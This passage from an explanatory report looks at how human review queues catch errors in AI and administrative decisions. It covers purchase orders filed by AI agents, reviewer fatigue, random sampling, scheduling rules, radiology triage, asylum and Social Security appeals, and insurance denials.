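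When several kinds of work compete for the judge's time, the best use of it also depends on whether reviewers or the AI are scarce. A strict judge that passes few errors is most useful for work where reviewers are scarce, and a lenient judge that rejects little good work is most useful where the AI is scarce.

The model counts approved outputs and assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they instead miss 20% of wrong outputs, 7.9% of the outputs they approve are wrong without the judge and 1.9% with it. The errors that get past a judge may be unusually hard to spot, but even if reviewers missed half of them, only 4.5% of approved outputs would be wrong. In this example, the judge reduces the error rate unless reviewers miss about 90% or more of the errors it lets through. A judge built on the same AI model as the agent might make the same mistakes, and would then let through far more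 than 20% of the wrong outputs.

### Whether more review can let more errors through

So far, sending too many cases has done harm by delaying them, but it might also tire the reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated one reviewer and 125 actions proposed by coding agents, about two thirds of them dangerous. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for a policy that sent everything.

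Turan assumed, without measuring fatigue, that the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, until reliability reaches its minimum of 20% after 65 reviews. If all 125 actions went to review, the reviewer would catch only 20% of the dangerous actions among the last 60, so it makes sense to let the safest-looking actions bypass review. Turan says that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue.

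Turan credits the modelling of tiring reviewers to FALCON, an earlier method for deciding when to defer to an expert that includes fatigue curves drawn from psychology. DeCCaF, another method that Turan cites, limits how many cases each expert receives and takes into account how serious different errors are, but it treats an expert's error rate as constant.

Anthropic's test with planted commands is consistent with fatigue, but it doesn't justify a limit of 25 actions or a target of 64%. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. Under the same formula, five reviewers with 25 actions each would catch every dangerous action, so the result supports adding reviewers at least as much as it supports sending them fewer actions.

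### The errors below the threshold

All of these rules depend on the software's estimate of risk, and reviewers can correct that estimate only for the cases they see. In one simulation by Lykouris and Weng, a platform receives text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The software starts with no data on videos and keeps them by default. When deciding what to review, it assumes a high benefit from reviewing any type it is uncertain about, which is a standard way to make a system explore. But text posts stay visible for longer, so their queue is always longer and reviewers always take them first. About 38,000 videos arrive, reviewers see none of them, and the software keeps them all.

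To fix this, Lykouris and Weng add a second queue that holds at most one post, reserved for types whose average harm is still unclear. Reviewers take that post first. This uses little of their time, because the number of such posts grows only with the logarithm of the running time. The second queue works for gaps in knowledge that show up as uncertainty in the software's own estimates. Lykouris and Weng assume that safe types never become dangerous. If one did, its old labels would still make it look safe.

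A random sample covers that case too, because the software's estimates don't affect which cases it includes. With the 8% threshold, 240 of the company's orders go through without human review each hour. If the estimates are accurate, about 3% of these are wrong. If the agents have begun to confuse two currencies and the software can't yet detect the mistake, the true figure could be 6%, and the reviewers' records on the orders they do see might look the same.

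Checking one unread order in a hundred takes about 12 minutes of reviewer time an hour. In a week of round-the-clock buying, that comes to about 400 orders and 34 hours of work, and it measures a 3% error rate to within 1.7 percentage points. That is usually enough to tell 3% from 6%. More precision is expensive, since halving the margin takes four times as many reviews:

| Margin of error, if 3% are wrong | Orders to check | Reviewer time |
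|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 280 | 23 hours |
| ±1 point | 1,120 | 93 hours |
| ±0.5 points | 4,470 | 373 hours |

Sampled orders have already gone through, so reviewers can check them when no held orders are waiting. If the six reviewers handled both kinds in the same line, even the 1% sample would raise the share of late starts from 8% to 13%. Together, the reviewers have about 60 minutes of idle time each hour, and the sample needs only 12 of those minutes. A held order would occasionally wait a few minutes while someone finishes a sampled one. If the threshold changes with the length of the line, the sample should include orders from busy hours, when riskier ones go through unread.

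A small sample can easily miss rare disasters. If the company checks 400 unread orders and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which is 300 wrong orders a week. The company can improve its chances of catching the costliest errors by sampling expensive orders more heavily, say 5% of them and 0.5% of the rest. It then has to weight the results, counting each error found among the expensive orders as 20 errors and each one found among the rest as 200.

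## In what order to review them

After the software sends purchase orders to review, a reviewer has to choose which to open next. Opening one makes the others wait longer, and near a hard deadline the choice determines which orders get reviewed at all.

### The oldest or the newest

*First come, first served* keeps the longest wait as short as possible, and most people consider it fair. *Last come, first served* means opening the newest order first. With six reviewers and 60 orders an hour, the average wait is 2.9 minutes under either rule, because the team does the same work at the same speed. But under last come, first served, an order that nobody opens straight away falls behind every later arrival. About 12 of a day's 1,440 orders wait more than an hour under this rule, while under first come, first served an order waits that long about twice a year.

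Even so, the team opens slightly more orders within ten minutes under last come, first served. The gap becomes much larger if the agents file 90 orders an hour, 25% more than the team can finish.

| Rule | Late or never opened, at 60 an hour | Late or never opened, at 90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8% | nearly all, eventually |
| Last come, first served | 6% | 26% |
| First come, first served, with expired orders removed | 1.4% | 20% |

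During busy periods, reviewing the oldest orders first makes many orders slightly late, while reviewing the newest first makes a few extremely late. Newest first is therefore better if any lateness counts as failure. Removing expired orders works better than either, and at 90 orders an hour it comes close to the best possible result, since the team can't finish more than 80% of them. The purchasing company therefore has little reason to review the newest orders first. A social media platform might have reason to do so if posts get most of their views in the first hour, because reviewing an old post would then prevent little harm.

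### The nearest deadline

*Earliest deadline first* means opening the order with the least time left. If every order has the same ten-minute limit, this is the same as opening the oldest order first. The two rules differ when suppliers' quotes lapse at different times.

*Elements of Scheduling* (2020) gives the classic proof of Jackson's rule, that reviewing orders by earliest deadline minimises the worst lateness. Suppose one reviewer plans to take order A just before order B, although B is due sooner. If the reviewer swaps them, B finishes earlier. A now finishes when B would have, but A is due later, so it is less late than B would have been. The swap therefore can't increase the worst lateness, and repeating such swaps sorts the whole queue by deadline. So if any sequence meets every deadline, this one does.

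The proof covers one reviewer and a fixed set of orders. *Optimal Deadline Scheduling with Commitment* (2011) reports that when tasks keep arriving, earliest deadline first still does as well as a schedule drawn up with full knowledge of the future, provided the system isn't overloaded. That result comes from computing, where a processor can pause one task for another, and it doesn't fully carry over to a team. For example, two reviewers might have two quick orders, which take two minutes each and are due in four minutes, and a slow one that takes ten minutes and is due in ten. Under earliest deadline first, both reviewers start with the quick orders, and the slow one finishes two minutes late. If one reviewer had started on the slow order while the other did both quick ones, all three would have been on time.

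Overload causes much worse failures. Suppose one reviewer has four orders that take five minutes each, due at minutes 5, 10, 15 and 20. The reviewer finishes all four on time. Now add another five-minute order due at minute 5. The reviewer finishes the first order on time and the other four late, although skipping one would have let the rest finish on time. Removing expired orders keeps the later ones on time in this example, because the software closes the extra order at minute 5.

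Removal doesn't help when a long review takes up the time needed for several short ones. Suppose one order takes ten minutes to review and is due at minute 10, while three others take four minutes each and are due at minute 13. A reviewer who goes by deadline finishes only the long one, but skipping it would leave time for the other three. Going by deadline also ignores what is at stake, so an order for printer paper with one minute left comes before an order for a crane with two minutes left.

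*Improving rewards in overloaded real-time systems* (2018) therefore uses earliest deadline first only up to 100% utilisation. Above that, it first calculates how much processor time each type of task should get to earn the most value. If a fifth of the purchasing team's 90 orders an hour are urgent and worth more to review, that means reviewing all 18 urgent orders and only 54 of the 72 ordinary ones. However, *Optimal Deadline Scheduling with Commitment* also reports that in overload, a rule that can't foresee arrivals can guarantee at most a quarter of what perfect foresight would achieve. That limit assumes the worst possible pattern of arrivals, which is much harder to handle than an ordinary surge.

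*Earliest-deadline-first service in heavy-traffic acyclic networks* (2004) distinguishes *firm* deadlines, after which finishing a task has no value, from *soft* ones, after which the result is still useful. The ten-minute limit is firm. If it were soft, a reviewer could reasonably postpone an order instead of skipping it.

### The cost of each minute

A deadline shows when delay becomes harmful, but not how harmful it is. Under the *c-mu rule*, reviewers open the case with the highest $c\mu$, where $c$ is the harm from delaying that case by a minute and $\mu$ is the number of such cases a reviewer can finish per minute. Here $c$ is not the number of reviewers, as it is in the staffing formulas.

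Suppose delaying a crane order costs €6 a minute and reviewing it takes ten minutes, so $c\mu$ is 0.6. Delaying an order for a spare part costs only €2 a minute, but the review takes two minutes, so $c\mu$ is 1. If the part goes first, the crane order waits two minutes, which costs €12. If the crane goes first, the part order waits ten minutes, which costs €20. The part should therefore go first, even though delaying it costs less per minute.

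In *When AI Is Not Enough*, a paper on AI in radiology, Cai and Zychlinski credit Cox and Smith with showing in 1961 that this rule is optimal for a single server when the harm from delay grows in proportion to waiting time. In a busy queue, cases that take long to review and suffer little from delay may wait almost indefinitely, which is worrying if complicated orders are also the most likely to be wrong. A later version of the rule is for harm that grows faster the longer a case waits. It compares how much harm one more minute of waiting would do in each case now, so a low-priority case moves up as it ages.

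Neither version fits a hard deadline, because all the harm comes at the moment the order expires. They don't fit online posts well either, because the harm depends on the number of views, which nobody knows in advance. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) develops a near-optimal ranking for such posts. A simpler compromise for the purchasing team is to rank orders by deadline while reviewers can still open everything in time, and by harm prevented per minute of review when they can't.

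### Urgent orders first

Many queues use just two levels of priority. Suppose 12 of the 60 orders an hour are urgent, perhaps because a production line has stopped. Reviewers open these before ordinary ones but don't interrupt a review already under way. An urgent order then waits only for a reviewer to come free and for any urgent orders ahead of it. With six reviewers, who can finish 72 orders an hour and are all busy 59% of the time, its average wait is

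$$W_{\text{urgent}} = \frac{0.59}{72-12}\ \text{hours} \approx 35\ \text{seconds}$$

An ordinary order also waits for the ordinary orders ahead of it and for urgent ones that arrive after it. This multiplies the wait by $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 6 at 83% utilisation:

$$W_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{W_{\text{urgent}}}{1-\rho} \approx 3.5\ \text{minutes}$$

Without priorities, orders wait an average of 2.9 minutes. Reviewing urgent orders first shortens their average wait by about 2 minutes 20 seconds and lengthens that of ordinary orders by 35 seconds. There are four times as many ordinary orders, so the overall average stays the same. Putting urgent orders first is worthwhile if a minute's delay does more harm to an urgent order than to an ordinary one. But it raises the share of orders that miss the ten-minute limit from 8% to 9%. Almost no urgent orders miss it, but 11% of ordinary ones do.

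The gain depends on keeping the urgent class small, but departments that want their purchases quickly have a reason to call everything urgent. If they label 80% of orders urgent, the wait rises to about a minute and a half for urgent orders and 8.8 minutes for ordinary ones.

An urgent order that the software mislabels as ordinary waits 3.5 minutes on average, longer than it would if the company had no priorities. The difference matters more when the time limit is tight. If urgent orders must start within five minutes, 22% would be late without priorities. With priorities, 0.4% of correctly labelled urgent orders would be late, compared with 25% of mislabelled ones.

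Even poor labels can shorten the average wait for urgent orders. Suppose the software recognises three quarters of urgent orders and wrongly marks a tenth of ordinary ones as urgent. Urgent orders then wait 82 seconds on average, but the quarter that the software misses wait 3.6 minutes. In general, the average wait for urgent orders falls as long as the software marks a larger share of them as urgent than it does of ordinary orders.

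### When an AI predicts the priority

*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) works out how to rank online comments for review when their labels come from an imperfect classifier. Its version of the c-mu rule uses the classifier's known error rates to average the delay costs of all the comments that receive a given label, whereas a naive rule assumes that every comment labelled toxic is toxic.

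Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of comments labelled toxic are toxic, as are 5% of those labelled safe. The harm per minute of delay grows in proportion to the time a comment has waited, and is ten times as high for a toxic comment as for a safe one that has waited equally long. A toxic comment takes four minutes to review and a safe one takes one, so the average review time is 2.8 minutes for comments labelled toxic and 1.15 minutes for those labelled safe. Taking the labels at face value gives the two groups relative harm rates of 10 and 1, but their true averages are 6.4 and 1.45. The naive rule, which uses the face-value rates, puts a comment labelled toxic that has waited ten minutes ahead of any comment labelled safe that has waited less than 41 minutes. The corrected rule, which uses the true averages, lowers that cut-off to 18 minutes, so reviewers reach toxic comments mislabelled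 as safe much sooner.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with real comments that crowdworkers had labelled as toxic or not. The classifier was right 88% of the time overall but only 55% for its worst class of comment. The corrected rule closed about 30% of the gap between the naive rule and a rule that knew the true classes. It also beat the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, many of which performed very badly. Lee and colleagues chose the delay costs and reviewing speeds themselves, so the 30% may not carry over to a working platform.

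Accuracy was a poor guide to which classifier suits a queue. Among 500 variants, the theoretical cost of waiting differed by up to 15–20% between models with similar accuracy, and some less accurate models did better. This cost depends on which cases a model gets wrong, so a company choosing triage software should ask for its error rates by type of case and calculate the delays they would cause.

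The method also needs those error rates to stay stable. Lee and colleagues warn that breaking news or a coordinated flood of toxic posts could change them, and that estimates based mostly on cases that people reviewed may be biased. The purchasing company already checks a random sample of unread orders, which would reduce that bias. It should also avoid taking the priority label from the agent that files the order, because an agent that misreads what it is buying can easily misjudge the urgency too.

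### Scans that the AI considers healthy

In the hospitals that Cai and Zychlinski describe, AI sorts scans into suspected positives and suspected negatives, and radiologists then review both groups, usually starting with the suspected positives. A sick patient whom the AI missed is among the suspected negatives and so usually waits longer for review.

Cai and Zychlinski rank the lines of suspected positives and suspected negatives by the average harm of waiting, the speed of review, the rate at which patients leave, and the value of correcting the AI's mistakes. Sometimes the suspected negatives should go first. In one of their examples, 15% of patients have the disease and correcting a missed case is worth 15 times as much as correcting a false alarm. By their formula, the suspected negatives take priority only if the AI detects fewer than about 26% of true cases, which would be very poor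 performance. In another example, correcting a missed case is worth 40 times as much as correcting a false alarm, and radiologists take longer to clear false alarms. The suspected negatives then go first even though the AI detects 90% of true cases. A hospital can't choose the order without estimating these values for its own patients.

The model includes an *anchoring effect*, meaning that radiologists need more time to overturn a wrong AI diagnosis than to confirm a correct one. If the effect is strong enough, the hospital may do better without AI triage. But the model assumes that radiologists eventually correct every mistake, which is hard to accept given the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. The model also counts each correction as a benefit, so the measured benefit can fall as the AI improves and makes fewer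 mistakes. This makes the model misleading for choosing an AI, though it is still useful for scheduling reviews with a given one.

Cai and Zychlinski also limit waiting times, citing English guidance that recommends reports within 12 hours for urgent patients. Their limits apply to the average wait of all patients who have the disease, so they do little to protect those the AI missed. If 90% of these patients wait one hour and the 10% whom the AI missed wait 20, the average is 2.9 hours, well within a 12-hour limit. A maximum wait for each scan, however the AI labeled it, would protect the missed patients better.

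### Newest first in the asylum system

The American asylum system has used last come, first served for much of the past three decades. People who are not in deportation proceedings apply to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), where an asylum officer interviews them. In January 1995, the agency's predecessor began interviewing the newest applicants first, according to USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Interview Scheduling*. The practice lasted until December 2014 and resumed on 29 January 2018.

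Interviewing the newest asylum applicants first was meant to deter weak claims. Applicants can get a work permit after their case has been pending for some months, so a long queue gives people with weak claims an incentive to apply. If officers interview new applicants within weeks, people with weak claims soon face deportation proceedings and have less reason to apply. First come, first served would strengthen the incentive by making every new applicant wait behind the whole backlog.

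The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 1995 reforms also delayed work permits, so any fall in applications that followed can't be attributed to interview order alone. USCIS's 2018 announcement includes no estimate of how many weak claims the policy would deter.

The 2018 policy disadvantaged people who were already waiting. Officers first took rescheduled interviews, then applications pending for 21 days or less, then everyone else from newest to oldest. An applicant who missed the 21-day window dropped behind every new applicant. CLINIC's *USCIS Asylum Division Quarterly Stakeholder Meeting*, published by a network of legal aid groups, records the agency's answer that 289,739 applications from before February 2018 were still pending. The agency also told immigration lawyers that it had no plans for a bulletin showing when older cases might come up. People with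 strong claims waited alongside those with weak ones, and their evidence grew older.

Policy has shifted between the two groups' interests. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces last in first out processing for affirmative asylum interviews* explains that the government switched to scheduling the oldest cases first in 2014 because some applicants had waited five years or more. The government later returned to newest-first scheduling, and in March 2024 it kept that order but assigned some officers to work forward from the oldest cases. Splitting the staff preserves some deterrence and ensures the oldest cases progress.

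The same incentive could arise in AI oversight if a person benefits while a review is pending. Suspending an adverse outcome during review, as in Colorado's August draft, gives people with weak objections a reason to request a review and to prefer a long queue. An AI agent waiting for permission to buy something gains nothing from delay, so deterrence is not a reason to review its newest orders first.

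### The Dedicated Docket

In May 2021 the Biden administration created the *Dedicated Docket*, a fast track in the immigration courts for families who had recently crossed the southern border to seek asylum. The goal was to decide their cases within 300 days of the first hearing. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that analyses court records, reported in *A National Assessment of the Biden Administration's Dedicated Docket Initiative* (2022) that judges had granted asylum in 2,894 of 39,187 closed cases, or 7%. Only 34% of the people in those cases had a lawyer, and 33% had filed an asylum application.

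About two thirds of the people never filed the document that a judge would have assessed, so the low grant rate mostly doesn't come from judges rejecting claims after a hearing. Even if every grant went to someone who filed, only about 22% of those who filed received one.

Speed plausibly caused part of this, because finding a lawyer and completing an application in a foreign legal system both take time. Two researchers at Harvard Law School's immigration clinic told the Harvard Gazette that 73% of deportation orders on the Boston docket went to people who weren't in court, and that many had never received proper notice. The clinic represents asylum seekers and wanted the programme to end, but its figures came from court records.

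The families on the docket also differed from other applicants. TRAC's *Unrepresented Families Seeking Asylum on "Dedicated Docket" Ordered Deported by Immigration Courts* found that half came from Brazil, Ecuador and Honduras, apparently because officials selected partly by nationality. One suggested reason is that officials expelled families whose home countries would take them back instead of placing them on the docket. If claims from the selected countries tended to be legally weaker, the docket would have had a low grant rate however quickly it decided cases.

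The figures also cover only cases that had closed, fewer than 40,000 out of more than 110,000. Cases without lawyers closed faster, so they make up too large a share of the early results, and the final grant rate could be higher. Some closed for reasons unrelated to asylum. By December 2021, judges had dismissed 7,053 cases because the government hadn't filed its charging papers in time.

Comparing the same judge's decisions on and off the fast docket removes differences between judges. TRAC's *Quality vs Quantity* (2022) found only three judges with at least 100 asylum decisions on each. One in Miami denied 97% of claims on the fast docket and 63% elsewhere, and one in San Francisco denied 55% and 44%. But one in Los Angeles denied a smaller share on the fast docket, 47% compared with 88% elsewhere. TRAC notes that the cases also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate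 the effect of speed. The data don't fully support its broader conclusion that the country can make asylum cases fast or fair but not both.

A company can test whether faster review changes the error rate more reliably than the courts did, by assigning some requests to a faster track at random. It should shorten only its own part of the process. A rejected loan applicant benefits from a shorter wait in line but still needs time to find a missing payslip. This risk is lower for orders from AI agents, because usually nobody is preparing a case while the order waits.

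### Fast tracks for approval

The Social Security Administration mainly fast-tracks claims it is likely to approve. Its Quick Disability Determination process uses a predictive model to find applications that will very probably succeed and whose medical evidence is easy to get. Its Compassionate Allowances programme identifies conditions, such as certain aggressive cancers, that clearly meet the legal definition of disability. Both fit the c-mu rule, since these claims need little work and waiting does the applicants great harm.

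If the software wrongly selects a doubtful claim, staff can return it to the normal process. If it overlooks a strong one, the applicant has to wait for the normal process. A sorting error therefore mostly causes delay, though delay is a serious loss for someone with a terminal illness.

A 2026 asylum rule speeds up cases that look weak. Under USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), officers can send some applications to immigration court without interviewing the applicant, though they must still offer an interview before granting or denying asylum themselves. USCIS (2026) said the change would reduce the backlog. In its cost table in the Federal Register (2026), the government acknowledges that some people the agency would have approved may wait longer.

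Applicants may also lose more than time. Immigration judges may now deny such applications "without a hearing", according to a footnote in the rule cited in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews*. If an officer wrongly judges an applicant ineligible from the paperwork alone, the applicant could then lose the case without ever speaking to a decision-maker.

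A lender that reviews its model's refusals could copy the Social Security approach. It could immediately reverse refusals caused by an obvious data error, such as another person's debt in the applicant's file, and give every other request a full review. If the software missed an obvious error, the applicant would still get an answer within Colorado's 45 days. The approach is riskier for the bank with held transfers, because wrongly approving a transfer releases money the bank may never recover.

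## Which errors can reach a reviewer at all

Sorting and fast tracks only help cases already in the queue. When review is one-sided, some errors never enter the queue, however well it is run. For example, only refused loan applicants have a reason to appeal, so a lender's wrong approvals stay out of its appeals queue.

### The chain behind each correction

Appeals correct an error only if the affected person notices it and appeals, a reviewer hears the case while the outcome still matters, the reviewer recognises the error, and the organisation carries out the correction. The share of errors that appeals correct is the product of the success rates at these four steps.

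Suppose an AI system at a benefits agency approves 20,000 claims and denies 10,000, with 1,000 mistakes in each group. Of the people it wrongly denied, 40% appeal. Reviewers hear 90% of appeals in time and reverse 60% of the wrong denials they hear, and the agency carries out every reversal. Nobody appeals an approval, but reviewers check a random 5% of approvals and catch 60% of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.)

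| | Wrong denials | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Enter the queue | 400 | 50 |
| Reviewed in time | 360 | 50 |
| Corrected | 216 | 30 |
| Left standing | 784 | 970 |

To correct as many wrong approvals as wrong denials, reviewers would have to check 36% of all approvals, or 7,200 claims.

Improving the reviewers has a limited effect here. The agency would correct 360 wrong denials if reviewers recognised every error, and 240 if they heard every appeal in time. It would correct 540 if everyone with a wrong denial appealed and the other rates stayed the same. An agency whose denial letters are hard to understand would probably correct more errors by rewriting the letters than by training its reviewers.

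The last step, correcting the error, can also fail. A remand only starts a new decision, which may repeat the mistake. A reversal does not help the claimant if the payment system never receives it.

### Social Security, stage by stage

The original reason for giving Social Security claimants several levels of appeal was that workers pay into the programme. Dubin writes in *Statement for the Record* that a wrongful denial therefore looked like "a form of theft". Claimants have no similar grievance about a wrongful approval.

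The agency's yearly charts show that in 2024, state offices denied 62% of claims at the first decision. Reconsideration, the first appeal, ended in an award 16% of the time. Administrative law judges allowed 51% of claims, and federal courts remanded 63% of the cases they decided.

These numbers come from different groups of applicants. The people whom judges heard in 2024 had mostly applied in earlier years, and many people stop after a denial. The rates therefore can't be combined to conclude that, out of 100 applicants, 38 would win benefits at once, about 10 at reconsideration and about 27 before a judge, for a total of three quarters. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program*, which covers a related benefit for people with low incomes, explains that only records that follow claims through every appeal give the complete picture. Even those records overstate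 the allowance rate for recent years at first, because the agency generally finishes allowances faster than denials.

Records of that kind exist for disabled workers, in the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024*. Of those who applied in 2019 and received a medical decision, 34% won at the first stage and 51% had won by mid-2024. So of roughly 835,000 people whom the agency first denied on medical grounds, about 213,000 later succeeded, or one in four. (Another 760,000 applicants never got a medical decision, most often because they hadn't worked enough in recent years.)

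Older figures from the National Academies break that quarter into two steps. Around 2004, 36% of denied applicants appealed, and about 67% of those eventually won, or 24% of everyone denied. Most people who are initially denied never appeal, so the high success rates at later stages describe only the minority who do.

### What a reversal rate measures

In the invented agency, 10% of denials are wrong. Suppose 10% of the people it rightly denied also appeal, and reviewers mistakenly reverse 10% of those denials. Reviewers then hear 360 appeals against wrong denials and 810 against correct ones. They reverse 216 and 81 of them, a reversal rate of 25%. If the rightly denied appealed as often as the wrongly denied, the reversal rate would fall to 15%, even though the AI and the reviewers would be just as accurate.

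The 81 mistaken reversals matter for another reason. Each turns a correct denial into a wrong approval, which nobody will appeal.

In disability cases, a reversal may not mean that the first decision was a mistake. Claimants send judges medical records that the state office never saw, and their health may have worsened in the year or more since they applied. Judges also see claimants in person, while state examiners usually decide on paper. In Dubin's view, reconsideration mostly repeats that paper review. This may be why it changes far fewer decisions than judges do.

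Judges also differ from one another. The independent Social Security Advisory Board was concerned that wide variation in allowance rates might mean judges were applying the law differently. Their overall allowance rate can also change on its own. NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), from an association of claimants' representatives, reports that judges allowed 45% of claims in 2023 and 51% in 2024, while the rates at the first two stages stayed fairly steady. A manager who treated the reversal rate as an error rate would have concluded that the state offices had got worse.

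Reversals of an AI system's decisions are easier to interpret if the company records what each one was based on. A lender can note whether the reviewer relied on a new payslip or on information the model already had. Only reversals based on information the model already had clearly count against it, but frequent reversals based on new payslips suggest that the lender should ask for payslips earlier.

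### Why the losing party starts the review

The legal scholar Steven Shavell gave the standard economic argument for relying on appeals despite these problems. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong, and Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals use this knowledge to save resources, because the higher tribunal has to hear only some of the cases. Appeals can therefore be a better use of resources than more careful first decisions. The argument also explains why the losing party, rather than the tribunal, chooses which cases to appeal.

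At the invented agency, reviewers handle about five appeals for each wrong denial they correct. If they picked denials at random, they would need to review about 17. Appeals require fewer reviews because people who were wrongly denied are four times as likely to appeal as people who were rightly denied.

Appeals separate wrong denials from correct ones only if the cost of appealing falls in the right range. Suppose a successful appeal is worth $10,000, and the chance of success is 60% after a wrong denial and 10% after a correct one. Appealing is then worth $6,000 on average to someone wrongly denied and $1,000 to someone correctly denied. If it costs $3,000 in time, fees and worry, only the wrongly denied will appeal, but if it costs $500, everyone will. When the dispute is over a $500 medical bill, an appeal is worth only $300 even to someone wrongly denied, and many people would rather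 pay the bill than spend a day on the phone.

AI may be making it easier to appeal. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages patients to use it against their insurers. This should help people who gave up because they couldn't write a good letter, but it could also overload the reviewers. Suppose AI tools raise the appeal rate at the invented agency from 40% to 80% for wrong denials and from 10% to 60% for right ones. Appeals rise from 1,300 to 6,200. If the reviewers can still hear only 1,170 in time and take them in no particular order, they correct about 91 wrong denials instead of 216. An agency that makes appeals easier therefore has to add reviewers or sort the appeals.

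Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* criticizes how the model treats litigants at trial and on appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996) explains that the dispute is about his assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If only people with good cases appealed and judges knew it, judges could reverse every decision without reading the file, and then people with bad cases would start appealing too. Shavell did not find the objection damaging. For a review queue, the assumption works as a sensible instruction to judge the file and not take a complaint as proof of an error.

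Shavell (2010) adds that an appellant may gain less from a reversal than society does, for example when the reversal makes new law. This gap is probably larger for AI decisions. If a model misreads one type of form, it will misread that form for everyone, but an applicant who appeals wins only their own claim. Applicants will therefore appeal less often than would be best for everyone the fault affects.

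### Checking approvals before payment

Shavell's argument does not help when the only person who knows about a mistake benefits from it. Social Security law addresses this by requiring federal staff to check state offices' approvals before payment. These checks began under amendments Congress passed in 1980, and the Social Security Administration must now check at least half of the approvals for adults' disability claims.

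The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for the 2024 fiscal year.

| | Claims | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals reviewed (51.3% of the total) | 354,496 | 100% |
| Returned to the state office | 14,616 | 4.1% |
| Expected to change to a denial | 5,707 | 1.6% |
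| Expected to remain denied after appeals | 3,143 | 0.9% |

In most of the returned cases the approval stood, so a flaw in the file usually didn't mean a wrong outcome. More surprisingly, the agency expects appeals to restore about 45% of the approvals that its reviewers overturn (last row). This suggests that 1.6% is a high estimate of clear mistakes among the approvals they checked. It doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, for the same reasons that a judge's reversal doesn't prove the first decision wrong.

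State offices may make far more errors against claimants than for them, but comparing this 1.6% with the quarter of denials that end in an award can't show whether they do. Judges look at a claim much later, often with new evidence and the claimant in the room, while reviewers of approvals look at it before the first payment. The reviewed approvals also aren't a random sample. Reviewers checked 72% of workers' disability approvals that also involved the low-income benefit and only 44% of those that didn't.

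The agency estimates that these reviews, together with a few thousand checks of people already receiving benefits, cost $74 million and will save $919 million, or about $12 for each dollar spent. Each review costs about $200, and each approval that ends as a lasting denial saves almost $300,000 in lifetime benefits, so the reviews pay well even at a 0.9% success rate. But because this calculation measures money and not accuracy, a review that found wrongful denials would look like a loss, although a wrongful denial can deprive a disabled worker of a similar amount. An insurer or lender that ranks its checks by money saved will end up with one-sided review for the same reason.

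### Whether review pushes the first decision

If reviewers can reach only one outcome, first deciders might choose the other to avoid being overruled. Suppose an examiner thinks a claim is valid with probability $p$. Any wrong decision costs the examiner one unit of regret, and a reversal costs $k$ more. In the invented agency, review overturns a wrong denial 21.6% of the time and a wrong approval 3% of the time. The examiner approves if

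$$p\,(1+0.216k) > (1-p)(1+0.03k)$$

If reversals don't bother the examiner ($k=0$), they approve any claim that is more likely valid than not. If $k$ is 5, they approve any claim with at least a 36% chance of being valid. If the agency then checks half of its approvals, as Social Security does, and still catches 60% of the wrong ones, that threshold rises to 55%. The examiner's decisions therefore depend on which kind of error is more likely to come back to them, and a large programme of checking approvals can tilt decisions towards denial even where only denials can be appealed.

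Shavell's later paper *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives* argues that the threat of an appeal can lead adjudicators to decide correctly in the first place. When they are unsure whether anyone will appeal, the threat works less well, some bad decisions get through, and society has to pay for actual appeals. But examiners might instead take less care because they expect someone else to fix their mistakes.

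The evidence from benefits agencies is thin. Social Security Administration staff say checking approvals may make examiners more thorough, but they leave this effect out of their savings estimate. A writer at the disability information site SSDRC argues in *When does a case go to the Social Security Disability review board?* that this checking makes state examiners approve fewer claims, but offers this as personal opinion. The judges' higher allowance rate in 2024 had no obvious effect on the first two stages, though one year is too short to rule out an effect.

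The mechanism is easier to predict for an AI model, whose developers may retrain it on the reviewers' corrections. In the invented agency, reviewers changed 297 denials to approvals and 30 approvals to denials. A model retrained on these corrections without adjustment will approve more claims, including bad ones, even though its original errors were evenly balanced. Developers can avoid this by weighting each correction to account for how likely that kind of case was to reach a reviewer, or by retraining only on a random sample.

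Legislation can create a similar imbalance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that some states are passing laws to ensure that a human takes part when an insurer denies a claim. These laws protect patients from wrongful denials, the error that hurts them most directly. They also make denials more expensive for the insurer to process than approvals, and leave nobody to notice when the software wrongly approves a claim.

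### Insurance denials

The largest current record of appeals against decisions that software increasingly helps to make comes from American health insurers. Much of it concerns *prior authorisation*, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that serve more than half of Medicare's members, and includes some figures for traditional Medicare. A second KFF report covers bills for care already given, under individual plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov.

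| Decisions | Denials appealed | Appeals that changed the decision | Denials changed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% | 1.8% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, bills, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

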